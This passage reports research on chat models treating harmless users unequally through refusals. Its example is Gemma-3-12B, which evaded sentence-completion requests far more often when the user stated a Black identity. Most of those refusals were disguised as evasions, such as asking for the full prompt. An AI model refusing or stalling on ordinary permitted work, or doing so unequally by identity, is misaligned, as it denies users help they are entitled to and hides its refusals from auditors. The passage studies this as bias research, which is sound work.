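Chat models can also treat harmless users unequally by refusing to help. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while in others the instruction was in African-American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

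Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. For Gemma-3-12B, stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by an estimated 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one. Nearly 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so an audit that counted only explicit refusals would have found 38 failures instead of 1,743.

Gemma evaded 630 of about 2,200 requests when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in African-American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the drop for African-American English therefore seems to come from leaving out the personal statement, although Haq and Saldías call the dialect prompts a "jailbreak" because refusals almost disappeared compared with the prompts that stated an identity. Singlish did lower the number further, to 16. Each dialect was represented by a single invented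 instruction, so other wordings might give different results.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also refuse toxic requests about some demographic groups more often than the same requests about others.
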